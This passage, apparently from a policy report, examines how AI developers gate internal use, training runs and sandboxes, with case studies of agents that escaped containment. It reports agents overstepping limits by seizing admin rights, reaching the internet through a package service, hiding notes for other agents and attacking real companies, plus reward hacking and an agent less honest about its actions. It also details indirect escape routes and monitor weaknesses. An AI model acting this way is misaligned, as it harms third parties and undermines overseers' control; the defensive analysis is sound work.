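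In describing its gate, neither company discloses which result would have kept the model out, how many transcripts the gate required, how large the first group of users was, or whether a model has ever failed. They also don't explain which changes to a model require a new review, although Anthropic describes reviewing one version of Mythos Preview and its staff went on to use several later ones.

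### What company policies require

The two gates exist alongside broader policies on severe risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

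At that level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. These safeguards must address both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, which OpenAI notes are a risk inside the company too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections.

Safeguards are hard to time because a company can only measure a model's capability after building at least an early version, which staff may already be using. OpenAI handled this sensibly with Astra by adding safeguards when it thought the model might be Critical, before formally designating it on 1 September. But Astra was the first model to receive that designation, which requires safeguards during development, and it was not one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. Those models therefore never had the designation. An ordinary gate on internal use needs to apply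 below the Critical level as well.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies more on published assessments. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that cover its models as a group. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. Risk Reports also cover a model that only staff use if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic presents the 24-hour review as a step in its own deployment process and does not say that the policy requires it.

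Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview deals mainly with use inside the company. It considers the threat that a model might use its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes later disasters more likely. Such a model could plant hidden weaknesses in code, corrupt the training data of future models, weaken safety research or copy itself out of the company.

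Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to carry out most of the actions Anthropic was worried about, so the company could not rely on limited access to rule any of them out. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", based largely on evidence about the model's behaviour and on monitoring. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It considered them tolerable for this model but said the same standard would not be enough for more capable ones.

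In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach certain capability levels in machine-learning research. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement depends on capability levels, as OpenAI's does, but also on the scale of deployment, so a small trial with powerful permissions could fall outside it.

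### Objections to a short internal review

A day is very little time to assess a model that can work on its own for hours. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that companies need to test models before deployment, but argues that such tests can't be the main means of control. It wants more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Even a week-long review, which would help by allowing longer sessions and closer reading, would still miss most behaviours that occur a few times in a million. Repeated authorisation would also give the approval an expiry date, which neither company describes.

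Critics can fairly object that staged deployment makes the company's staff and systems part of the experiment. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* says, "Deployment, it seems, is the safety test." Anthropic's own account largely supports this. Monitored use by staff is still less risky than public release, provided that the first users work with limited credentials and data that the company could tolerate losing. The main weakness in February was that Mythos Preview went from a small group to widespread use in a single step. Anthropic could have opened the code-hosting system, chat and computing jobs one at a time, and reviewed the monitoring results before each.

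The narrow range of test settings is easier to widen. Anthropic plans more rehearsals and more tests inside the software its agents actually use. It could also build a library of past incidents and run every new snapshot through similar situations. This would not catch new kinds of failure, but two later models repeated the old kinds often enough to make it worthwhile.

Some critics doubt that the tests measure the right thing. *GPT-6 Astra*, an online critique of OpenAI's card, objects to both companies drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of problems in everyday tasks. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that a model could pass every evaluation with fairly simple strategies if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing, though he still thinks Anthropic is right about Mythos Preview. The variant with test awareness suppressed partly answers his argument, because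 a model that hides its behaviour only when it suspects a test should do worse there. It is less useful for detecting a model that misbehaves only in a few rare situations.

The developer also runs the review itself, and the leaders who approve access probably want the model for their own research. Another problem is that AI does much of the checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the concern that when evaluators come largely from the same family as the model under test, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That paper covers a later model, but Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise and rate the training transcripts of Mythos Preview. Human attackers from the security team and direct study of the model's internal activity reduce the reliance on AI evaluators but do not remove it.

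Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, though every model in the study could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to do so. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that when the testers started the model partway along a path towards sabotage, it continued about twice as often as its predecessors. Such results would help someone decide whether to allow internal access, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes outside testing as a condition for granting it. Requiring outside testing for every snapshot would slow development a lot, so a reasonable compromise might be to require it before the first wide internal use of a much more capable model.

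Anthropic also did not publish its assessment of Mythos Preview until 7 April, six weeks after staff began using the model. Its first Risk Report under the new policy came out in February, the same month that staff gained wide access, but the most capable model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6. The worst behaviour had not yet appeared in February, and the policy let Anthropic judge whether an internal model posed significant extra risk. Even so, Anthropic was already concerned enough to create a special review for this model. The policy could require a short public notice, without sensitive details, whenever a model needs such a review.

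## When may a training run that uses tools start or continue?

A gate on internal use comes too late to govern a model's first contact with outside systems. Developers don't review a model for internal use until staff have a use for it, and it becomes useful largely through reinforcement learning (RL), during which it already runs commands and calls services. When Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back for 24 hours in February 2026, its reviewers were partly examining RL that had already happened.

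The trouble at OpenAI also began in training. The first entry in the company's timeline of the Hugging Face incident is the start of a training run for an experimental model on 7 May. OpenAI dates an agent's failed attempt to get out through the package service to 8 May, also during training. Seven weeks later, on 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test took control of that service. Willison (2026) highlighted the timeline's first entry and suspected that training was the key to what went wrong, which OpenAI's later findings largely support.

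### Attempts during the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes (an episode is one try at one task) and succeeded in about 0.01%. About a fifth of the attempts worked, which is a high failure rate for a barrier meant to stop them. At these rates, a training run of a million episodes would produce about 500 attempts and 100 successes.

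Because people can't read that many transcripts, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 summarise and rate them. The company also monitored the new model's internal activity across RL transcripts on a large scale. The rates are best treated as estimates. They are too low if the reviewing model missed subtle cases, and too high if it counted harmless troubleshooting, such as retrying a refused connection. Such a review also can't undo the effect of an episode already used in training.

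### How a run can teach a model to make contact

In RL, the score often depends only on the result. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task that needs a file it can't reach within its limits. Fifteen attempts stay within the limits and score 0, while one fetches the file by a forbidden route and scores 1. A common form of RL compares each score with the group's average, here 1/16. The forbidden attempt is 15/16 above the average, so its steps become more likely. Each of the others is 1/16 below, so staying within the limits becomes slightly less likely. If all 16 had stayed within the limits, their scores would have been equal and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

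OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed its training runs. In one, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a practice social media site, but the site's interface had no way to do this. The agent gave itself administrator rights it was not meant to have and changed the time. In another, an agent meant to recreate a software library got access to the original and copied it into its answer. Both agents earned a positive reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

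Rewards like these may help explain why probing rose during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents, by contrast, stayed roughly flat, but the serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The messaging often began when an agent left a note for its own later use. Other agents found the note, inferred that they were not alone and started to reply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, where exchanging messages with other agents is useful.

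These findings come from one company's review of its own runs, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. Because OpenAI applied these monitors retrospectively, a change of monitor partway through the run is unlikely to explain the rise, though a change in the mix of tasks might. OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the model's later conduct. Events in July make this more plausible. OpenAI had rebuilt the package service, which wiped the agents' message board, but agents trained while that board existed soon set up a second one by a different method.

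A developer can reverse the incentive by giving credit to a model that reports a broken task and stops. OpenAI says it is extending its use of graders that do this and also assess how the model reached its result. In the example above, the 15 attempts would earn credit for an honest report, and the sixteenth would lose its advantage.

### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

After linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code and then decided on each workload separately. To resume, a workload had to meet conditions on its environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review.

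OpenAI treated the model behind the incident more strictly. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it, and moved the saved versions into restricted storage. It was right to treat this model differently, because a better sandbox doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

For its latest models intended for release, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks. It announced this on 18 August, along with the requirements it was now applying:

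- stronger isolation for any workload that executes code written by a model
- network controls designed so that one compromised service can't by itself open a way to the internet
- monitoring of all RL and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol
- the strictest security for work with Astra and for all cyber-related work

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, and many Astra workloads had still not moved by mid-August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the pause, while the largest planned RL runs stayed on hold.

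For its largest run, OpenAI wanted evidence about the model as well as its surroundings. It used smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Outsiders can see that OpenAI took longer and did more work, but because it did not name a test result the large run had to reach, they can't tell what finding would have kept the run on hold.

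Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, as it announced at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Pausing particular environments disrupts training less than stopping a whole run, because training can continue on other tasks. It is unclear what Anthropic had to establish about an environment before using it again.

### The event of 20 September and the wider pause

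Just over three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the live internet and then used a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The August requirements partly worked, since monitoring caught the contact during the run, but the network controls failed to prevent it.

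OpenAI responded with a broader pause than in August, covering training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. Before that, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed what they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training.

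In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that its tests had found no easy way for agents to both reach the internet and hide their activity from its monitors. This is a fairly weak standard, because it allows for routes that take some skill to use and routes that monitors would notice only after contact had occurred. Finding and fixing several flaws is useful, but it can also be a sign that more remain. A stronger condition would have been that another round of attacks, run after the repairs, found no new route to the internet.

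OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own statement that it met the conditions for the restart.

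In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that frontier models should train with no live internet access, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. The company cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet and repeatedly has its strongest models look for ways out. A model also needs a safety review before it can move from research to use by staff, and another before release. Because the first rule covers only live access, it leaves room for a service that supplies stored copies of web pages. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used such a service to do more than read.

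At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not covered by the pause, for separate reasons. Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to start further RL from the same base model, which would let it keep the costly earlier training without building on the faulty later stage. Similarly, a developer whose run has rewarded forbidden contact could go back to a snapshot saved before the first known case.

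### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

Anthropic has since moved a gate earlier, to before a model has any tools. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted more time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, and that it was strengthening its RL environments. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay.

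Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes the condition for extending the postponement: "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This sets a date for the decision but leaves the standard to Anthropic's judgement. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. When a newly trained model advances Anthropic's capabilities, the company also plans to try waiting 14 days before using it to help build more powerful models. The wait would give researchers time to examine the finished model, but it would not limit contact with outside systems during the RL that produced it.

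### A safety case for a training run

On 29 September, two days before it resumed training, OpenAI published guidelines for a more systematic approach to RL. It proposed building towards a safety case for frontier training, which would give a developer something definite to check before a run starts or continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and treat them as arguments about deploying a system, whereas OpenAI applies the idea to a system that is still being trained.

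The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal, which relies on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not staff or customer use of models. The table applies the proposal to contact with outside systems. The second column lists measures from OpenAI's guidelines, and the third gives a reason each claim might still be false.

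| What the case must show about contact | Evidence or measure | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows every route out and has closed or controlled it | Attacks on the sandbox, the research systems and every service the model could touch | A permitted service has an undiscovered flaw, as OpenAI's package service did |
| The barriers will hold against this model | Attacks by snapshots from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis | Later snapshots are more capable than those used in the attacks |
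| Training does not reward forbidden contact | Checks of training data by agents and people; graders that penalise hacking the environment | Some broken tasks remain, and a grader misses how the model solved them |
| Good behaviour in tests is genuine | Tracking of whether the model recognises tests, with thresholds that block progress | The model suspects a test without writing this down |
| Staff would find out in time to stop serious harm | Live monitoring that misses few cases, alerts to a person on call, automatic pauses | The model hides its actions, or does harm within minutes |
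| Investigators could reconstruct what happened | Transcripts in storage that nobody can alter | The evidence lies in an outside system, beyond the developer's records |

The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, training could teach the model to stop writing it down, and monitors would lose their best evidence.

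A case would need numbers as well as this list. As a rough guide, the expected number of unnoticed contacts in a run is

N × a × s × m,

where N is the number of episodes, a is the share in which the model tries to get out, s is the share of those attempts that succeed and m is the share of successes that monitoring misses. With a million episodes and Anthropic's rates for Mythos Preview, a is 0.0005 and s is 0.2. If monitoring missed one success in ten, the run would have 10 unnoticed contacts and 90 that staff learned about. Improving the barriers until only one attempt in a thousand succeeded would cut the expected total to 0.5, or 0.05 unnoticed.

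This sum is too optimistic if one escape makes others more likely. In OpenAI's training runs, agents that found a way out shared it, so later agents did not have to discover it. Monitoring can also fail along with the barriers if an agent that has escaped can hide its actions. Developers therefore have to argue in the safety case that agents can't pass on what they learn and that no single flaw defeats both the barriers and the monitoring.

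The value of a also changes during a run, so an argument that was sound at the start may not remain so. Large runs make such changes easier to detect because they include so many episodes. At a rate of 0.05%, a run that completes 100,000 episodes a day would contain about 50 attempts daily, and chance alone would usually move that figure by about seven either way. A jump to 80 would therefore be noticeable on the first day. A developer could list such a jump in the case as a reason to pause, and decide beforehand who has to approve a restart. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI already has an AI reviewer check its frontier RL runs at the end of each turn, so OpenAI probably has the data to detect these jumps.

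OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Zvi is unsure the plan would be enough, but thinks full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it was. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but in its accounts of the October restart it emphasized tests, repairs and monitoring and did not present a completed case.

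On 1 December, OpenAI proposed requiring all companies to show adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI wants to set thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning produces many of those gains, so the other evaluations would have to detect when a training run has made a model much better at using tools.

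## What enforces the limits once a run begins?

Developers can argue in a safety case that the barriers around a model will hold, but software has to enforce them once the run begins. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the Hugging Face incident. In its first public statement, OpenAI described a "highly isolated environment" where models could use the network only to install packages through an internal service. Agents got out through that service. The boundary around a run has several layers, and each works only if certain assumptions about the others are true.

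METR publishes detailed documentation on these layers for Hawk, its platform for running evaluations. Hawk builds on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and uses a plugin the institute released for running sandboxes at scale on a cluster of machines that share work.

### From the virtual machine outwards

The simplest kind of sandbox is a container, a closed-off part of a computer that shares the machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) with everything else on it. As METR's *Isolation Levels* explains, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. A virtual machine gives the sandbox its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that keeps virtual machines apart. This protection fails if that software has a flaw the agent can use, and it does not limit where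 the agent can connect. On 9 July 2026, two agents in OpenAI's tests each gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network rules blocked the connection.

Network rules stop the sandbox from opening connections that nobody has approved. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox can at first reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers in the same sandbox. In Hawk's strict mode, only the settings for the whole evaluation can allow more connections, and Hawk won't start a task that calls for internet access those settings don't grant. These rules work only if the agent can't edit them, so they have to run outside the sandbox. When Claude Code runs on a user's own computer, Anthropic's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination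 before making the connection for the sandbox.

Separate rules on the surrounding cluster help when a sandbox's own rules are too loose. METR applies one policy to every Hawk sandbox on the cluster, whatever the task's author requested. The policy blocks access to the platform's internal network and to the addresses from which cloud machines collect credentials. It identifies sandboxes by their labels, so it depends on the software that creates the sandboxes to label them correctly.

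An allowlist blocks a run from reaching any destination not on the list. This is enough only if the listed destinations are safe whatever the agent sends them, which is hard to guarantee for a large website. METR's proxy normally lets a sandbox only read from a listed host, but METR warns that the web address in a read request can carry data out, and that the rule doesn't control what the host does in response. Allowlists can also grow long for convenience. In OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which covers its coding agent Codex, the ready-made list for common software has 71 domains, including google.com, azure.com and github.com, and anyone can publish on several of the 71.

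Supporting services, such as a package service or a store of web pages, also give the developer one place to filter and log requests. This protection depends on the service doing only its intended job, even when a client tries to misuse it. That is a demanding condition because the service often has wider network access than the sandboxes that use it.

A developer can also keep credentials out of the sandbox, so that an agent can't copy them, share them or use them elsewhere. In Hawk, a trusted program outside the sandbox calls the model, and the sandbox never receives the key. If an agent needs a private code repository, the proxy can add the credential after the request has left the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes cloud sessions in which a proxy similarly replaces a limited credential with the user's real GitHub credential, and the agent can upload changes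 only to the branch it is working on. Both designs depend on the permitted requests being harmless and on no site sending the credential back in its reply.

OpenAI's agents instead shared a credential for the package service. In June 2026, they used it to obtain administrator credentials. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell which run sent a request, although OpenAI's controls were partly meant to make a model's network actions traceable.

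The last layer prevents a workload from changing its own network limits. Without it, an agent that gains control of one machine could open a new route for itself. On 19 July, agents with administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster created public entry points that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. OpenAI then blocked the creation of such entry points. This layer works only if the agent can't take over the account or system that has the right to change network rules.

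A milder version of this problem occurs in coding tools for customers. If a command fails because of the restrictions described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which by default needs the user's approval. A company can turn this option off and can stop its developers from adding permitted domains, but it has no equivalent way to stop them from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.

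### How a sandbox without direct internet access can still reach the internet

A sandbox with no direct outbound access can still reach the internet if code inside it can make a permitted service send a request the code specifies and return the response.

One way to check whether a sandbox is offline is to draw every machine as a point, with an arrow to each machine it can connect to or instruct. The sandbox is offline only if no chain of arrows leads from it to the internet. Its own network settings show only the arrows that start at the sandbox. Adding a service to the allowlist also brings in every arrow that starts at that service, including any added later.

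A sandbox can't reach outside systems through a package service that holds copies collected in advance and has no outside connection. If the service fetches missing packages on request, it gives the sandbox an indirect connection to the outside, and the limit then depends on the service's software refusing every other kind of request. Indirect connections can be less obvious than this. METR points out that when an evaluator approves a range of addresses, the sandbox can also reach anything that a machine in that range relays.

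Claude Code's cloud sessions have a network setting called None, but a safety evaluator can't rely on it to keep a session offline. A session on that setting can still contact Anthropic's model service, and GitHub operations go through a separate proxy. Connectors, which link Claude to other services the user has chosen, also keep working because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic documents this openly, and the design is sensible for customers who want help with their code.

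Tools on a model provider's own servers create a similar route. If a model under test uses its provider's web search, the search doesn't pass through the sandbox, so the sandbox's rules don't apply to it. METR advises evaluators to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access. Hawk can reject requests for these tools in strict mode if the platform's operator has enabled that restriction. The error message doesn't name the setting that would allow the tools, because the model under test may read it.

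### OpenAI's design before and after July 2026

After agents took control of its package service, OpenAI first tried to repair it. On 5 and 6 July, the company removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions it knew about and limited the requests that agents could make. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet through it again using a previously unknown flaw. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily cut off all outbound access from these sandboxes, and it later removed the package service from them.

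In August, OpenAI announced a broader redesign.

| Layer | Before July 2026 | Announced redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Confining code | A separate container for each run | Sandboxes based on virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network rules | Set outside the container, with strictness varying by workload | Separate controls at the sandbox and at the cluster |
| Destinations | Package service, cached web access, both or neither | A short approved list; at most cached web access for high-risk workloads |
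| Supporting services | A shared package service with its own internet connection | Services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Credentials | One package-service credential shared by many workloads | Fewer standing privileges |
| Changing network limits | Agents with administrator rights created public entry points | Technical controls against new outbound paths, even from a compromised service |
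| Testing the boundary | Tested and validated before the incident | Regular automated attacks by OpenAI's own models |

The redesign extends OpenAI's earlier rule that compromising one service must not be enough to open a route to the internet. The company wants few or no routes out even if an agent controls an entire cluster. It also requires stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as a program that opens a file the model wrote.

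OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from both direct and indirect internet access, which addresses the main weakness of the old design. But it still allows them cached web access for specific tasks, and it can approve live fetching through the same service for other research workloads. The ban on indirect access therefore depends on whether that service restricts agents better than the earlier web cache did in May.

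OpenAI announced many of these changes before finishing them, so the table describes a plan more than a finished system. The configuration error of 20 September suggests that at least one workload still lacked a second barrier that worked when the first failed.

The regular attacks matter because a boundary can weaken after passing a test. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from human error or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Someone who gives a service a new connection may not know which sandboxes depend on that service being isolated.

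### When two controls fail together

OpenAI's plan relies on controls that are independent of one another. Suppose, for illustration, that two controls each fail once in 100 runs. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same run is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose both controls get their list of approved destinations from the same configuration service, and all their failures come from errors in that service. When one control fails, the other fails too, so they fail together about once in 100 runs, and the second control adds almost no protection.

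Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. Let p be the chance that each control fails in a given run, and let c be the chance that the shared service fails and disables both. When the service works, each control still fails independently with probability

q = (p − c) / (1 − c),

so the chance that both fail is

c + (1 − c)q².

The table uses p = 1/100.

| Share of each control's failures caused by the shared service | How often both fail | Expected joint failures in 100,000 runs |
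|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 | About 20 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 | About 108 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 | About 500 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

If even a tenth of the failures come from the shared service, joint failures are almost eleven times as common as with independent controls. Adding a third control that depends on the same service would barely change the bottom two rows. To reduce joint failures, a developer should usually look for what the existing controls share before adding more.

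Controls can be independent against one kind of failure but not another. In Hawk, the rules for a single task and the rules for the whole cluster both run on Cilium, which is network software. The cluster rules still apply if a task's author makes a mistake, but a flaw in Cilium could disable both sets. OpenAI's two new network layers will be independent only to the extent that they don't share settings, software or administrator accounts. In the old design, the virtual machine and the network rules were fairly separate, but the network rules allowed connections to a package service that many sandboxes shared.

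The calculation treats failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate. This assumption doesn't hold when an agent is searching for weaknesses, because an agent that exploits a flaw once can probably do so again until someone repairs it. One in 10,000 is therefore too optimistic an estimate for two barriers that an agent keeps attacking, although it is reasonable for two independent accidents.

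### Rules of order within a run

Developers can avoid some of these problems by opening and closing access in a fixed order. Many tasks need the internet only at the start, to install software, so developers can close the connection before the agent starts work.

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the steps Codex takes before its agent starts. The system creates a container, copies in the user's code and runs a setup script with internet access. It then removes secrets, such as access keys, and applies the agent's internet setting, which is off by default. All outbound internet traffic passes through a proxy.

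This order assumes the setup step is trustworthy. A malicious package that the script installs will still be there when the agent starts, and a downloaded file can contain hidden instructions for the agent. Turning the connection off makes it much harder for either one to send data out. Codex can keep the prepared container for up to 12 hours to speed up later tasks, so one bad download can affect several of them.

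The agent also must not be able to influence the next setup. If a script installs whatever a project file lists, and the agent can edit that file, the agent can choose what the script downloads next time. A key stored in the wrong place can also remain available to the agent after setup. Codex removes the values that a user has marked as secrets, but the agent can still access ordinary environment variables (settings that programs can read).

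Claude Code's cloud sessions also run a setup script in a fresh virtual machine before the agent starts. But the default network setting then lets the agent reach package registries, GitHub and other listed domains. This is convenient when a task turns out to require another package, though Codex's default is safer for untrusted code.

A setup step would also suit many training and test environments, because the agent would no longer need to reach a package service during the run. This doesn't work for tasks that are partly about choosing the right software.

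### Checking the isolation before the agent starts

A developer can also keep the agent from starting until a check has confirmed that the limits are working. A useful check would run from inside the sandbox and do the following:

1. Try to reach an outside address directly, and expect a refusal.
2. Ask each permitted service to fetch something outside its purpose, and expect a refusal.
3. Try every connection the task needs, and expect it to work.
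4. Repeat the first attempt from a machine that is known to be online, to make sure that the outside address was not simply down.

If any result is wrong, the run doesn't start. The second test checks for known indirect routes but can't detect an unknown flaw in a service. The third prevents the developer from giving the agent an impossible task. A check like this would probably have revealed the open connection in Irregular's practice network before Anthropic's models used it.

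Current tools do only part of this. Hawk's strict mode blocks a run from starting if a required control is missing. But METR says that Hawk doesn't yet probe for ways the agent could get out, or automatically validate the settings before a cybersecurity evaluation. METR tells users to inspect the final network settings themselves before a sensitive run.

Inspect works with several kinds of sandbox, including those on an evaluator's own computer and those from cloud companies. METR warns that the network guarantees of its Kubernetes sandboxes, which use UK AISI's plugin, do not automatically apply to the other kinds. Readers therefore can't tell what a model could reach just from a report that the test ran in Inspect.

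The sandbox for Claude Code on a user's own computer has a riskier default. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead. An unattended test or training run should use this stricter setting, because there may be nobody there to read the warning. Newer guidance from Anthropic also includes a manual check that tries to create a file where the sandbox should forbid it. If the file appears, the user needs to make sure the sandbox is on.

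Isolation that passes a check at the start can still fail later in the run. OpenAI's redesign includes automated probes that regularly test whether the controls still work.

### The costs

Tighter isolation can make a test less realistic. Before building its own plugins for Inspect, the AI Security Institute found that some existing sandboxes could run Python code securely but kept agents from using the internet or files. In certain Hawk sandboxes, the proxy accepts a connection before reaching the destination machine, so a port scan, which looks for services running on a machine, shows every port as open. This would distort a test of whether a model can explore a network, so METR tells evaluators to use another kind of sandbox for such tasks.

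Stronger confinement also limits what software can run. None of Hawk's hardened sandboxes gives a task access to a graphics processor, which much machine-learning work requires. An evaluator who needs one has to run that part of the task in an ordinary container, without a separate kernel. Some virtual machines can't run older 32-bit programs or a web browser's built-in sandbox. Confinement can also slow programs down considerably. On one of Hawk's restricted networks, a script launching programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 on an open network. The difference disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once.

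At OpenAI, replacing the research environment took substantial engineering work and, according to OpenAI, brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

Finally, strict limits can break tasks without anyone noticing. A download from Hugging Face, for example, needs two hostnames on Hawk's allowlist besides the obvious one. If the evaluator leaves them out, the run starts normally, but the connections fail during it. OpenAI says finding the right domains for Codex may take some trial and error.

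Such tasks can also lead a model to test the boundary, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task did. METR recommends launching one small run before scaling up, which gives the evaluator a chance to find these tasks while few agents are working on them.

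## What happens when a model is told it is offline and is not?

A boundary can also be missing from the start, so that a model reaches outside systems without breaking through one. This happened in the capture-the-flag tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, where Claude was told in its prompts that it was offline, but the practice machines were online.

Anthropic searched for such cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. It began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Four of the six runs affected the same company. Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations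 it had reached by then had noticed the activity.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed the count and the diagnosis. The first search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. That brings the total to seven runs and means the connection was open about three months earlier than April, the date Anthropic first gave.

### The four incidents

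Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In three of the incidents, the model contacted outside systems only after it had failed to break into its practice target or had lost contact with it.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the practice target without success, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. In all four runs of this test, the model ended up attacking that company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the closely studied run, it also downloaded users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

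Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet almost immediately. A document in its scenario told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist, so the model set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that an outsider following the traces of AI agents on the open web also correctly identified the package.

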